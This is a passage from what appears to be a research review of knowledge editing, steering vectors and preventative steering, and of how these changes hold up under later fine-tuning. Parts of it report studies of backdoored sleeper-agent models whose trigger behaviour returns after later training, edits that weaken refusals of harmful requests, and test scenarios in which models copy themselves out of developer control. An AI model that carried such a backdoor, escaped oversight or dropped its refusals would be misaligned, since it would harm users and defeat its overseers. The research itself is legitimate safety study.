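The amount of text also differed enormously, but giving AlphaEdit many different rewrites of each claim produced no consistent gain. Rewritten sentences are not the same as varied documents, though, and the effects of fine-tuning on paraphrases also spread poorly. Some of AlphaEdit's disadvantage may therefore come from what the text contained rather than from calculating the change instead of training it. Fine-tuning a model on the same sentences AlphaEdit received would help separate these explanations.

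The low rank of a ROME update is probably not the obstacle, because Slocum and colleagues got strong results from a LoRA of the same rank, 1, after ten passes over the documents. However, LoRA usually changes many matrices, while ROME changes one.

AlphaEdit is also only one editor, and its performance varies a lot between models. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores near zero on Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral after sequential edits. Suresh and Hariharan found that its advantages didn't carry over evenly to newer models. The largest model in their reproduction of the original results had 8 billion weights, compared with 70 billion here. Slocum and colleagues also say they edited the up-projection, whereas this family of methods edits the down-projection. That may be a mistake in the description, but editing the wrong matrix could have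 hurt the results.

AlphaEdit's failure here is consistent with its near-perfect scores elsewhere, because the usual test measures only whether the new answer has become more probable than the old one, in the original wording or a paraphrase. An edit can pass that test without changing how the model programs an oven. The comparison is therefore good evidence that AlphaEdit, used this way, doesn't teach a model a complicated story, but weaker evidence about what weight edits could do in general.

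### Training a model to accept what the prompt says

Sutradhar and Roger tested whether prompted facts have to be shallow. They trained one model on documents about thousands of different false facts, with the relevant fact in a marked part of each prompt. They then gave it facts it had never seen.

On simple questions, the share of answers that used the new fact without mentioning the prompt rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The starting figure is low partly because of the scoring. In a similar test, the original model's answers agreed with 30% of the facts, but they usually mentioned where the facts came from, which counted as failure.

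The trained model also reasoned from the new facts nearly as often as models trained on each fact separately, except when the facts were about events after the knowledge cutoff. But it abandoned the new facts more often than those models did when a user asked it to reconsider and then said that authoritative sources disagreed.

In this experiment, the prompt supplies the fact and the weights determine how the model treats it. Ordinary prompting therefore seems to produce shallow belief partly because of how training has taught the model to treat prompts, and not only because the fact is absent from the weights. A further round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt. This improved some scores, but Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that it may have taught the model to hide its source without deepening its belief in the claim.

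### When fiction starts to seem real

Document training can damage beliefs unrelated to what the documents teach. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call one form of this "reality drift". They used documents to teach Qwen3 14B unusual habits, such as promoting itself. Afterwards, the model gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real, up from 3%. The figure for Harry Potter rose from 1% to 55%.

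Much of this damage depended on when the model was trained on the false facts. Companies usually turn a pretrained base model into a chat model with further training. Nutter and colleagues trained a LoRA on the base model, then added the resulting weight change to the finished chat model. This model gave the Tyrell Corporation an 18% chance of being real and Harry Potter a 25% chance. In a smaller test with five false facts, this approach avoided 73% of the drift on made-up names. It taught the facts slightly less strongly, scoring 82 out of 100, while training the chat model directly scored 93.

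The tag that Slocum and colleagues used also reduced the drift considerably, but somewhat weakened the habits being taught. Højmark and Scheurer, who removed the tag so that models would use the facts more, found that one model ended between 2% and 10% of its answers in gibberish.

We can't easily compare these side effects with AlphaEdit's. Editing studies mostly check whether closely related facts stay the same, while Nutter and colleagues checked whether the model could still tell real things from invented ones.

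### What later fine-tuning does to an edit

Developers often fine-tune a model again after changing it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) wrote facts into several models, fine-tuned the models on unrelated tasks, and tested the facts again. The table shows edit success after 1,000 edits from zsRE, a set of factual questions, followed by fine-tuning on common-sense reasoning.

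| Model and editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, AlphaEdit | 93.23% | 50.45% | 24.36% |
| Llama 2, MEMIT | 51.38% | 46.52% | 10.22% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.13% | 54.52% | 24.74% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.85% | 43.51% | 81.22% |

Cheng and colleagues describe the fall from 93.23% to 50.45% as the largest, although full fine-tuning reduced the same edits to 24.36%. The results vary too much for a single rate of decay to be meaningful. On GPT-2 XL, full fine-tuning erased most of the AlphaEdit edits but slightly improved the MEMIT ones. On GPT-J, it left the MEMIT edits almost intact (99.1% before and 98.7% after).

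AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite the null space freely because ordinary knowledge doesn't use it. This is hard to reconcile with gradient descent, which builds each change to a down-projection from the keys that the training text produces. If those keys have almost no component in the null space, the change will barely affect it.

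Another possibility is that fine-tuning changes earlier layers, which then compute a slightly different key. In the cake example, suppose the key moves from (1, 1) to (0.6, 1). The original matrix now gives 340 instead of 350. The AlphaEdit version gives 400, so only 60 of the 100 degrees it added remain, because its whole edit depends on the key's first number, the one that changed. The version edited with the simplified ROME formula gives 420, which keeps 80 of the 100.

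Some evidence supports this explanation. Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning only the layers they had not edited caused more decay than fine-tuning all the layers. But fine-tuning only the edited layers also removed edits, so changes to the keys can't be the only cause.

They also report that fine-tuning moved the activations further, and in a more consistent direction, than editing did. We can't tell from this whether the two methods produce the same internal shift, because the fine-tuning taught reasoning tasks and the edits taught facts.

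Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether edited facts are more fragile than ordinary ones under the same training. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on web text, factual statements, film reviews or instructions, then compared its retention of 50 edited facts and 100 facts learned in pretraining. The model retained close to 80% of the pretrained facts throughout, but usually retained a smaller share of the edited ones. Edits made with ROME and MEMIT were retained worst after three of the four kinds of training, but ROME's were retained best after training on factual statements in the same format as the edits.

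Wen and Zhang found that facts taught by fine-tuning a single layer were also less durable than pretrained facts, so the weakness isn't unique to calculated edits. Part of the weakness may come from teaching a fact in one sentence, whereas pretraining usually presents it in many contexts.

The comparison is also biased. Wen and Zhang chose pretrained facts that the model already gave with high confidence, and the edits had to override facts of the same kind. The model could therefore start with a weaker preference for an edited answer over its alternative than for a pretrained one. Matching the two groups on confidence before the later training would be fairer.

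Freezing layers helped edits last in their experiments. When the edit was in layer 1 of 48 and later training changed only the layers after 40, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones. When they trained only five neighboring layers at a time, edits survived worst if those layers included the edited one. This seems somewhat at odds with Cheng and colleagues' finding about unedited layers, though the two studies used different editors and training tasks.

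Neither study tested facts taught through varied documents, which might last longer because the model has learned to use them in many settings. One encouraging report appears in a reply to Højmark and Scheurer's post. A research team used documents to teach facts to the 120-billion-weight Nemotron 3, and the model still acted on them after chat training. The reply doesn't give a retention rate or compare these facts with edited ones.

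## Brevity and refusal edits under later training

Edited facts often fade under further fine-tuning, and edited behavior might too. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues edited the weights of five chat models to make them answer more briefly or refuse harmful requests less often. They then gave the models ordinary further training and measured the behavior and the edit separately, so that if the old behavior came back, they could check whether training had undone the edit.

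### Strengthening what a matrix writes

A fixed steering vector needs a bias to hold it, and many models have none. Glass and colleagues got around this for brevity by amplifying a direction instead of adding a constant. Let $d$ be the brevity direction, scaled to length one, and let $W$ be a matrix that writes to the residual stream. For an input $z$ the matrix writes $Wz$, and the part of this along $d$ is $d\,(d^\top Wz)$. Amplification adds that part again, multiplied by a strength $a$:

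$$Wz + a\,d\,(d^\top Wz) = (W + a\,dd^\top W)\,z$$

The right-hand side is again one matrix times $z$, so an engineer can calculate the new matrix once and save it in place of $W$ without changing how the model is run. Projection is the case $a = -1$.

Suppose the stream has two numbers, the brevity direction is (1, 0) and $a$ is 0.5. Amplification then multiplies the first row of the matrix by 1.5:

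$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1.5 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The input (1, 1) used to produce (3, 3) and now produces (4.5, 3). The input (1, −2) still produces (0, −6), because that output has no component along the brevity direction to amplify. The output for (−1, 0) goes from (−2, 0) to (−3, 0), further away from brevity. A steering vector would have pushed all three outputs in the same direction.

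Amplification can only strengthen a tendency that is already there. The direction came from comparing prompts with and without a request for a very brief summary, and every test prompt included such a request. The edit therefore made models respond more strongly to a request for brevity, but the experiment doesn't show whether it also shortens answers when the prompt doesn't ask for brevity.

*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) introduced the operation and used it to strengthen refusal. Glass and colleagues applied it to brevity, using an automated search to choose its strength at each layer, aiming to shorten answers with little change to the model's predictions on ordinary prompts. In early tests, a strength of 1 at every layer produced broken text.

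### Five models after further training

Each edited model went through two kinds of further training, separately. One was supervised fine-tuning on 262,144 examples from OpenOrca, a public collection of instructions with answers. The other was reinforcement learning, in which a second model scored the edited model's answers. Both changed all the weights.

Both setups pushed slightly against the refusal edit. About 0.1% of the OpenOrca answers (roughly 260) were refusals, and the scoring model gave harmful answers low scores. Neither setup pushed much against brevity.

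The table shows mean answer length in tokens.

| Model | Original | Edited | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

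The mean of 68.6 isn't typical of any of the models. The three Llama models' answers stayed as short as the edit had made them or became shorter, while SOLAR's returned to their original length. Qwen's answers regained most of the length they had lost, but they were so short to begin with that the edit had removed only 14 tokens.

Reinforcement learning without the edit left the mean length at 95.9 tokens, so most of the brevity in the last column comes from the edit. Glass and colleagues report no such control for supervised training. Training on OpenOrca alone might have shortened the Llama models' answers, which would make those models weaker evidence that the edit lasted.

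The refusal edit was less durable. Averaged over the five models, the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 90% to 6% with the edit, then rose to 61% after supervised training and 7% after reinforcement learning. Glass and colleagues calculate how much of an edit's effect remains as

$$\frac{\text{original} - \text{after training}}{\text{original} - \text{edited}}$$

By this measure, the refusal edit lost 69% of its effect under supervised training and 2% under reinforcement learning. The models again differed widely. After supervised training, Llama 3 8B kept 56% of the effect, while SOLAR refused slightly more often than before the edit (62% compared with 60%).

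This measure slightly understates the edit's lasting effect because it uses the original model as the benchmark. Supervised training also raised the refusal rate of the unedited SOLAR, from 60% to 79%, and the edited SOLAR still refused 17 percentage points less often than that after training. Glass and colleagues take their controls as evidence that the training didn't simply make every model refuse. But SOLAR was the only unedited model whose refusal rate had much room to rise, and it rose, while the other four already refused at least 96% of the time.

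Glass and colleagues warn against comparing reinforcement learning with supervised training, and the results don't show that reinforcement learning weakens edits less. The two used different data, and the supervised runs had a learning rate ten times as high and more than twice as many updates. The results may also differ because reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model itself writes, and the edited models rarely wrote a refusal for it to reward.

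### Measuring whether the edit is still there

In the two-number example, what the matrix writes along the brevity direction depends only on its first row. That row is (2, 1) before the edit and (3, 1.5) after it. For a real matrix the corresponding row is $d^\top W$, and the recovery ratio compares its length at three stages:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{trained}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}{\lVert d^\top W_{\text{original}}\rVert - \lVert d^\top W_{\text{edited}}\rVert}$$

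The ratio would be 1 if later training returned the row to (2, 1), and 0.5 if it stopped halfway, at (2.5, 1.25). The average across the 20 runs was 0.004, so training reversed 0.4% of the edit's change in length on average, and less than 2% in every run.

Length alone can mislead, though. The row (1, 2) would give a ratio of 1 because it is as long as the original row, (2, 1), even though the two rows differ. If training changed (3, 1.5) to (2.9, 1.7), the ratio would be near 0 because the length barely changed. Glass and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the edit the whole weight update cancelled, taking direction into account. It cancelled 0.09% on average and 0.79% at most.

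The recovery ratio was not significantly correlated with how much of the behavior returned (r = 0.23, p = 0.32). Still, the run that cancelled most of the edit, SOLAR's refusal edit under supervised training, was also the one in which most of the behavior returned.

These figures are less surprising given how little the training changed the weights. On average, it changed what the matrices write along the edited direction by 1.21% of the original strength. That is about twice the change along a random direction, so training did act on the edited direction in particular. But in the example, where the edit strengthened the row by half, a 1.21% change straight back toward the original would undo only 2.4% of the edit, so a recovery ratio near zero was almost guaranteed. It is more interesting that such small changes brought back so much of the behavior.

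### Ways around an intact edit

The edited matrix multiplies its input, so training can cancel the edit's effect by changing that input. In the example, given the input (1, 0), the original matrix writes 2 along the brevity direction and the edited one writes 3. If an earlier layer now supplies (0.67, 0), the edited matrix writes about 2, even though its weights haven't changed. Another matrix could also write −1 along the same direction, or a later layer could respond less to it. Many layers can each contribute a small part of the correction.

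Nadaf's experiments on emergent misalignment had a similar outcome, since fine-tuning could produce the behavior without writing along the direction that later layers read.

Glass and colleagues didn't trace how their models recovered the behavior. They measured only the matrices that write the outputs of attention and of the MLP, so the decisive changes could lie elsewhere. They suspect that the recovered behavior no longer depends on the original direction. One could test this for the brevity edit by steering the retrained SOLAR along that direction again and checking whether its answers get shorter.

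Later training can undo an edit. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), researchers erased one clause of a logical formula from small networks. Fine-tuning on unrelated clauses could bring the erased one back, and the weights moved in almost exactly the opposite direction to the erasure. This may be partly because a small network has fewer other ways to recover the clause. The kind of erasure may also matter. One of the methods subtracted a weight change that training had produced, and such a change may be easy for gradient descent to retrace. There is no similar reason to expect gradient descent to produce the pattern of a calculated amplification, or its reverse.

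### Behaviors that came from training

Behavior taught by fine-tuning can fade just as badly. The most direct evidence comes from de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They started with two versions of Qwen3 32B that other researchers had trained to answer in line with a philosophy of impermanence. The training was meant to make the model less self-interested, and the test was how often it would kill someone or copy itself out of its developers' control in invented scenarios. One version had only been fine-tuned on example answers, while the other had first been trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy.

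De la Fuente and Conmy then fine-tuned both versions on generic requests unrelated to the philosophy. At its worst point, the version trained only on example answers had lost 88% of the effect, compared with 39% for the version also trained on the documents. Each figure comes from a single run. In smaller comparisons, behaviors taught by LoRA and by full fine-tuning persisted about equally well.

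This gives some support to the idea that varied documents make a change last longer. The similarity between the 88% and the 69% that Glass and colleagues found for refusal means little, because the later training was so different. Qwen had generated the answers to the generic requests, presumably before it learned the philosophy, so training on them would pull the model back toward its earlier behavior even though none of them argued against impermanence.

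The timing of the generic examples also mattered. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed them into the fine-tuning from the start, the model kept the new behavior and most of its score on hard science questions. Adding the examples afterwards brought the score back up but weakened the new behavior.

Some trained behaviors seem to disappear and then come back. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication of earlier work on backdoors, trained Llama models to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Whether later training removed this behavior depended on the model, the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and how the researchers had produced the training answers. Training the 70-billion-weight models to talk like pirates stopped the hostile phrase, but it returned when the researchers trained them to talk normally again. In other runs,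 the phrase faded early in the later training and came back before the end. One 8-billion-weight model kept the behavior through every kind of later training that didn't badly damage its other abilities.

Later training can suppress a behavior without removing its cause from the weights, whether the behavior came from fine-tuning or from a direct edit. The model's behavior after that training therefore may not show what the weights still contain.

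Changes made during pretraining may last longer. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models whose pretraining text portrayed AI favorably remained better aligned than a baseline after both went through the same chat training, which included about 4 billion tokens of supervised examples. That is a demanding test of durability, but the chat training also taught safe behavior, so it didn't counteract what the models had learned. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), continued training removed many of the benefits of a persona taught from the start of pretraining, but some advantage in the model's values persisted.

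### Both routes under the same later training

No study seems to have compared how an edited behavior and the same behavior taught by fine-tuning hold up under identical later training. Glass and colleagues note that they didn't make this comparison. Their controls come close, since the original models had learned to refuse through training and kept that habit after supervised fine-tuning (90% before, 94% after). But the fine-tuning data rewarded refusing, which reinforced the trained habit and worked against the edit.

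Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) made the comparison for erased knowledge in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*. They removed what two models knew about 11 concepts, such as Harry Potter, using three kinds of weight edit and two kinds of fine-tuning. They then retrained every model on text about the erased concept, leaving out passages that contained answers to the test questions. The table gives accuracy on those questions as a percentage of the original model's.

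| Method | Type | Gemma 2 2B, erased | Gemma 2 2B, retrained | Llama 3.1 8B, erased | Llama 3.1 8B, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PISCES | Weight edit | 14.3 | 51.5 | 7.7 | 65.4 |
| MEMIT | Weight edit | 16.1 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | Weight edit | 24.5 | 79.5 | 73.6 | 102.3 |
| RMU | Fine-tuning | 21.8 | 79.4 | 8.3 | 93.2 |
| ELM | Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 15.0 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 103.1 |

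PISCES, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed, lasted best. It finds features of the concept inside the MLP weights and removes them, whereas MEMIT and AlphaEdit rewrite individual facts. On Llama, those two lasted no better than fine-tuning, so calculating a weight change isn't enough to make it durable. MEMIT did well on Gemma, but it had also cut the model's general knowledge score to 57% of the original, so the model may have been too damaged to relearn much.

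Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, repeated the comparison with 18 concepts and multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. In Llama, retraining brought accuracy back to 70% and 76% for two fine-tuning methods, but only to 35% for a new weight edit. Suslik and colleagues suggest that methods that locate knowledge and then edit it are inherently more resistant to relearning.

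The word "inherently" overstates the result, because the new edit also changed the token embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model, while the fine-tuning methods had concentrated on the MLP layers. When Suslik and colleagues added the same embedding edit to the two fine-tuning methods, their scores after retraining fell to 47% and 52% on Llama. On Gemma they fell to 47% and 42%, compared with about 44% for the full weight edit, so the weight edit had no clear advantage there once every method included the embeddings. Much of the apparent difference between editing and training came from which parts of the network each method changed.

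These experiments also retrained the models on the concept they had lost, which is harsher than ordinary fine-tuning, and forgetting a subject isn't the same as acquiring a habit. A fairly simple experiment could test brevity directly. One copy of a model would get the amplification edit and another would train on short answers, until both wrote answers of the same length and scored similarly on other tasks. Both copies would then get the same further training, and the experiment would be repeated with different shares of long answers in that training data. This would be like stopping therapy and medication in similar patients to see who relapses. A third, unmodified copy should get the same further training, since SOLAR's refusal rate shows how much that training alone can change a model.

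## Steering against sycophancy and hallucination, in use and in training

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) proposed preventative steering, a surprising way to keep a model from learning an unwanted trait. The developer adds that trait's vector during fine-tuning and stops adding it afterwards. The more obvious method is to fine-tune as usual and subtract the vector whenever the model is in use.

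Researchers have compared the two methods mainly on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (presenting made-up information as fact).

### How to extract a persona vector

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. It is computed as a difference in means with some extra steps, which *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) summarizes. A language model answers questions that tend to bring out the trait, first under an instruction to show it and then under the opposite instruction. For sycophancy, the first instruction might be to agree with whatever the user believes. A second model discards any answers that don't show the intended behavior.

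The developer then takes the difference between the two sets' mean activations at each layer, using the steered model's own activations over all the answer tokens. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) used five pairs of instructions and averaged the five vectors, which should reduce the effect of any one instruction's wording.

Nadaf derived the persona subspace for broad misalignment from identical answers paired with different descriptions of the writer. Here the two sets of answers differ in content, so the vector can reflect any feature that tends to distinguish them. For example, the set with invented facts may also contain fewer refusals to answer.

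Steering vectors built for other purposes can also reduce sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for critical roles such as a skeptic or a judge reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a vector built to target it on a Gemma model, and 98% as much on a Qwen model. The role vectors had low cosine similarity with the sycophancy vector, but they may still act through the same mechanism.

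### Why adding a trait can leave less of it in the weights

Drake and Eberstadt think training compensates for steering, which would explain why steering away from misalignment backfired in their models. By the same reasoning, if a vector already produces part of the behavior in the training text, training should change the weights less.

Suppose the training text is easiest to predict when the activation has a value of $t$ along the trait's direction. The weights supply $w$ and the vector supplies $c$. With a squared error, the loss and the push that gradient descent gives to $w$ are

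$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w + c - t)^2, \qquad -\frac{dL}{dw} = t - w - c$$

The push disappears when $w = t - c$. The developer then removes the vector, so only $w$ remains. The table shows what happens if $t$ is 3 and $w$ starts at 0.

| Added during training | Loss at the start | First push on the weights | Left after removing the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
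| 5 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

In the last row, the vector adds more of the trait than is needed to fit the training text. Training compensates by reducing the trait in the model, so the finished model has less of it than it started with.

Grant and colleagues tested this account by training Qwen2.5 7B on openly malicious advice. They measured the cosine between the trait's vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activation. Before training, the average was 0.012 without steering and −0.021 with the vector added at a strength of 2. Adding the vector therefore changed the data's effect from pushing the model toward the trait to pushing it away. The cosine changed sign near the strength that gave the lowest loss, as in the table.

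The finished models also mostly behaved as expected. On a scale from 0 to 100, the "evil" score was 91.7 after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.3 after preventative steering at strength 2, and 2.8 at strength 9. When a model that already had the trait was trained further, its score ended up 61 points lower with preventative steering than without it. Without the vector, the steered model's activations lay further from the trait than the original model's.

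### What the simple account leaves out

According to the table, a vector just strong enough to cancel the push should leave none of the trait in the weights. In the experiment, the push reversed at a vector strength below 0.75, yet a model trained with the vector at strength 1 still scored 63.3 for the trait.

One reason is that training can teach the trait through other directions. When Grant and colleagues deleted the part of the gradient along the trait's vector, without steering, the model became almost as malicious as before (89.6 compared with 90.0). Nadaf's filter on weight gradients had failed similarly. Forcing the part of the gradient along the vector to point away from the trait did work, with a score of 0.5 after one pass over the data, but longer training made the model incoherent.

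Unlike deleting part of the gradient, adding the vector changes what the later layers receive, so it can change the error that training corrects through every route. But at strength 2 the vector raised the average loss on the answers from 3.70 to 3.97, so it didn't make the training text easier to predict overall. The loss on the few words that express malice may still have fallen, a question Grant and colleagues leave open.

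Another possibility is that the model learned the trait but shows it only when the vector is present. If any unfamiliar vector could serve as such a cue, training with a random one should also reduce the trait once the vector is removed. But models trained with a random vector of the same length kept 98% of the trait, and models trained with a sycophancy vector kept 95%. Context still mattered somewhat, because changing the system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) removed most of the malice that remained after preventative steering.

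Preventative steering also blocked some harmless learning. In one version of the training data, every malicious answer was in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 50.8% after fine-tuning with preventative steering at strength 2.

Results for the two traits in this section were weaker. At strength 1.5, the sycophancy score fell from 94.1 to 56.2. The hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0 on Qwen2.5 7B at strength 2, and barely moved on Qwen3 4B even at strength 3. Even without steering, the training data pushed Qwen3 4B slightly away from the hallucination vector. If training on the data doesn't produce the trait through that direction, adding the vector doesn't reduce how much the weights have to learn.

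### Teaching new facts without more hallucination

Chen and Arditi summarize the original experiments on preventative steering in a September 2025 post, *follow up experiments on preventative steering*. Those experiments found that the method suppressed traits on data that would normally produce them and largely preserved accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

Fine-tuning a model on facts missing from its earlier training data can make it hallucinate more. The model has little basis for distinguishing true facts that postdate its knowledge cutoff from invented ones, so it may learn to make unsupported claims. Chen and Arditi trained Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 facts from after its cutoff, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. Accuracy on the facts rose from about 6% to 93%, and hallucination also increased.

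They then found the strength at which each method returned hallucination to its original level, a score of about 20 out of 100. Subtracting the vector while running the fine-tuned model required a strength of 2.0, which cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered the MMLU score. Adding it during fine-tuning, or preventative steering, required a strength of 1.25, which left accuracy at 79% and preserved the MMLU score.

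This is a good comparison because both methods started with the same data, used the same vector and reached the same hallucination score. The difference must therefore come from when the researchers applied the vector and whether they added or subtracted it. Perhaps ordinary fine-tuning stored the new facts partly in the hallucination direction, so subtracting the vector removed them along with the hallucinations. Because training with the vector already supplied that direction, the model would have had to store more of the facts elsewhere. Comparing the two fine-tuned models' internal shifts on questions about the facts would test this.

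Chen and Arditi also tried preventative steering on medical answers that don't teach any of the traits. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their usual levels to about zero, and MMLU accuracy hardly changed. This resembles the last row of the table, where the vector supplied more than the text required. The hallucination score could be near zero because the model now declines questions it could answer, and a multiple-choice test like MMLU might not reveal this.

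### The November 2026 audit

MMLU is also a poor measure of safety. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether preventative steering changes how often models refuse harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned each of three models on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination. During fine-tuning, they added the vector for that trait at one layer, at strengths from 0 to 3.

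HarmBench measures how often a model complies with a set of harmful requests. The table gives compliance after fine-tuning without steering and with steering at strength 3, along with the trait score at strength 3. Without steering, the trait scores were between 89% and 100%.

| Trait in the data and vector | Model | Compliance, no steering | Compliance, strength 3 | Trait score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
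| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5 14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

With the hallucination vector, compliance fell by 39 to 85 points, far more than hallucination did. MMLU accuracy varied by no more than 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths, and the answers stayed coherent, so a developer who checked only accuracy and coherence would not have noticed that refusal had changed.

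The change was mostly an improvement. Training on hallucinated answers had apparently weakened the models' refusals, since without steering they complied much more often than the same models trained on sycophantic answers. Tang and colleagues suggest that preventative steering largely counteracted this. That would make sense if the hallucination vector includes some general willingness to answer anything. Because the vector supplied that willingness during training, the weights would have needed to change less to produce it.

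The gap between the two effects may be partly an artifact of scoring. Hallucination scores started near the maximum, where a model's tendency to hallucinate can fall considerably while it still hallucinates in nearly every test answer. Most of the drop in compliance came at strengths up to 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96% on every model. A test with easier questions, on which the fine-tuned models hallucinated only half the time, would show changes in hallucination more clearly.

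The sycophancy vector produced small, inconsistent shifts in compliance. On the larger Qwen model, HarmBench compliance showed no net change, but compliance with unsafe prompts from another collection, XSTest, rose from 42% to 59%. On Llama, HarmBench compliance rose slightly and XSTest compliance fell slightly. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that steering was harmless or dangerous, depending on the test.

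Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small sycophancy shifts could be noise. Even the hallucination results don't change steadily with strength. On Llama, compliance was 14.5% at strength 2.25 and rose again to 22.0% at strength 3.

The audit also tested subtracting the vectors during use, but the results don't show which method works better, because subtraction had far less to remove. The researchers subtracted vectors from the original models, whose trait scores were only 4% to 34%, whereas preventative steering had to counteract fine-tuning that raised those scores to 89% or more. Subtraction brought the scores below 6%, but it made answers much less coherent in one case, Llama with the hallucination vector. The audit measured refusal only for preventative steering, so it doesn't show whether subtraction also affects refusal.

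### Why a harmless vector can affect refusal

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found that steering in use can weaken refusal, even when the vector's purpose is unrelated to safety. Vectors that made models more helpful with innocent requests, or better at producing a particular data format, also made them more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Overlap with the model's refusal direction seems to explain much of this. That direction is the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine similarity between this direction and vectors for various behaviors in six models. In five of them, the more a vector pointed toward refusal, the more it reduced harmful compliance, with correlations of −0.92 to −0.95. The smallest model, with 3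 billion weights, showed no such relationship.

The sycophancy vectors in that study pointed away from refusal, and adding them generally made models more compliant. By the reasoning in the earlier table, a model trained with such a vector should refuse more once the vector is removed. In the audit, however, HarmBench compliance fell on only one model, stayed level on another and rose on the third. Overlap with the refusal direction therefore doesn't yet reliably predict the effects of preventative steering. The two teams extracted their vectors in different ways, which may explain some of the mismatch.

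Developers may be able to remove the side effect from the vector itself. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, used gradient descent to find a direction whose removal restores refusals while preserving the vector's intended effect. On Qwen2.5 14B, steering raised average compliance with harmful requests from 9.0% to 26.8%. Projecting out the known refusal direction reduced compliance to 18.8%, while projecting out the learned direction reduced it to 7.5%, with little loss of the intended behavior.

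The last figure is lower than the unsteered model's, so the remaining vector may have strengthened refusal slightly. This is possible because the method rewards any increase in refusal of harmful requests. Nobody seems to have tried vectors cleaned in this way for preventative steering, where removing the overlap with refusal might be counterproductive. If the hallucination vector protected refusals in the audit through that overlap, a cleaned vector would protect them less.

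### Training a model toward an honesty direction

Preventative steering tries to keep a direction out of the weights, whereas a small experiment in *Representation Tuning* (Ackerman, 2024) tried to put one in. *Representation Engineering* (2023) had shown that adding an honesty vector to a model in use made it give honest answers, while subtracting the vector could make it lie. Ackerman fine-tuned Llama 2 13B Chat so that it would need no vector in use.

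The main term in the training loss was zero when the activation pointed in the same direction as the honesty vector and grew as the angle between them widened. A smaller term for predicting the correct answer kept the output from degenerating. For comparison, Ackerman trained other models only to give the correct or incorrect answer to true-or-false questions.

An early version of the experiment compared the models' activations with the vector. In the model trained on activations (here toward dishonesty, the opposite end of the direction), they matched it strongly from the targeted layer onward. The model trained on answers showed no such pattern.

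The strong match is expected because the loss directly rewarded it. In the other model, training on answers changed behavior without noticeably moving activations along the extracted direction. But those answers were single letters, A or B, and a model could learn to pick the right letter without becoming more honest in general. We therefore can't conclude that training on honest conversations would have the same effect.

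The models' behavior fits this explanation. Both kinds of training worked on simple factual questions like those in the training data. On 20 morally awkward questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the activation-trained model more honest than the original in 65% of cases and less honest in 15%. It judged the model trained on answers more honest in 30% and less honest in 30%. When the original model was steered, it was judged more honest in 60% and less honest in 20%, too small a difference from activation training to be significant with so few questions.

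Training on activations changed only some of the attention matrices, while training on answers changed all the matrices in the same layers. This could explain some of the difference in how far honesty spread.

### Matching the whole activation

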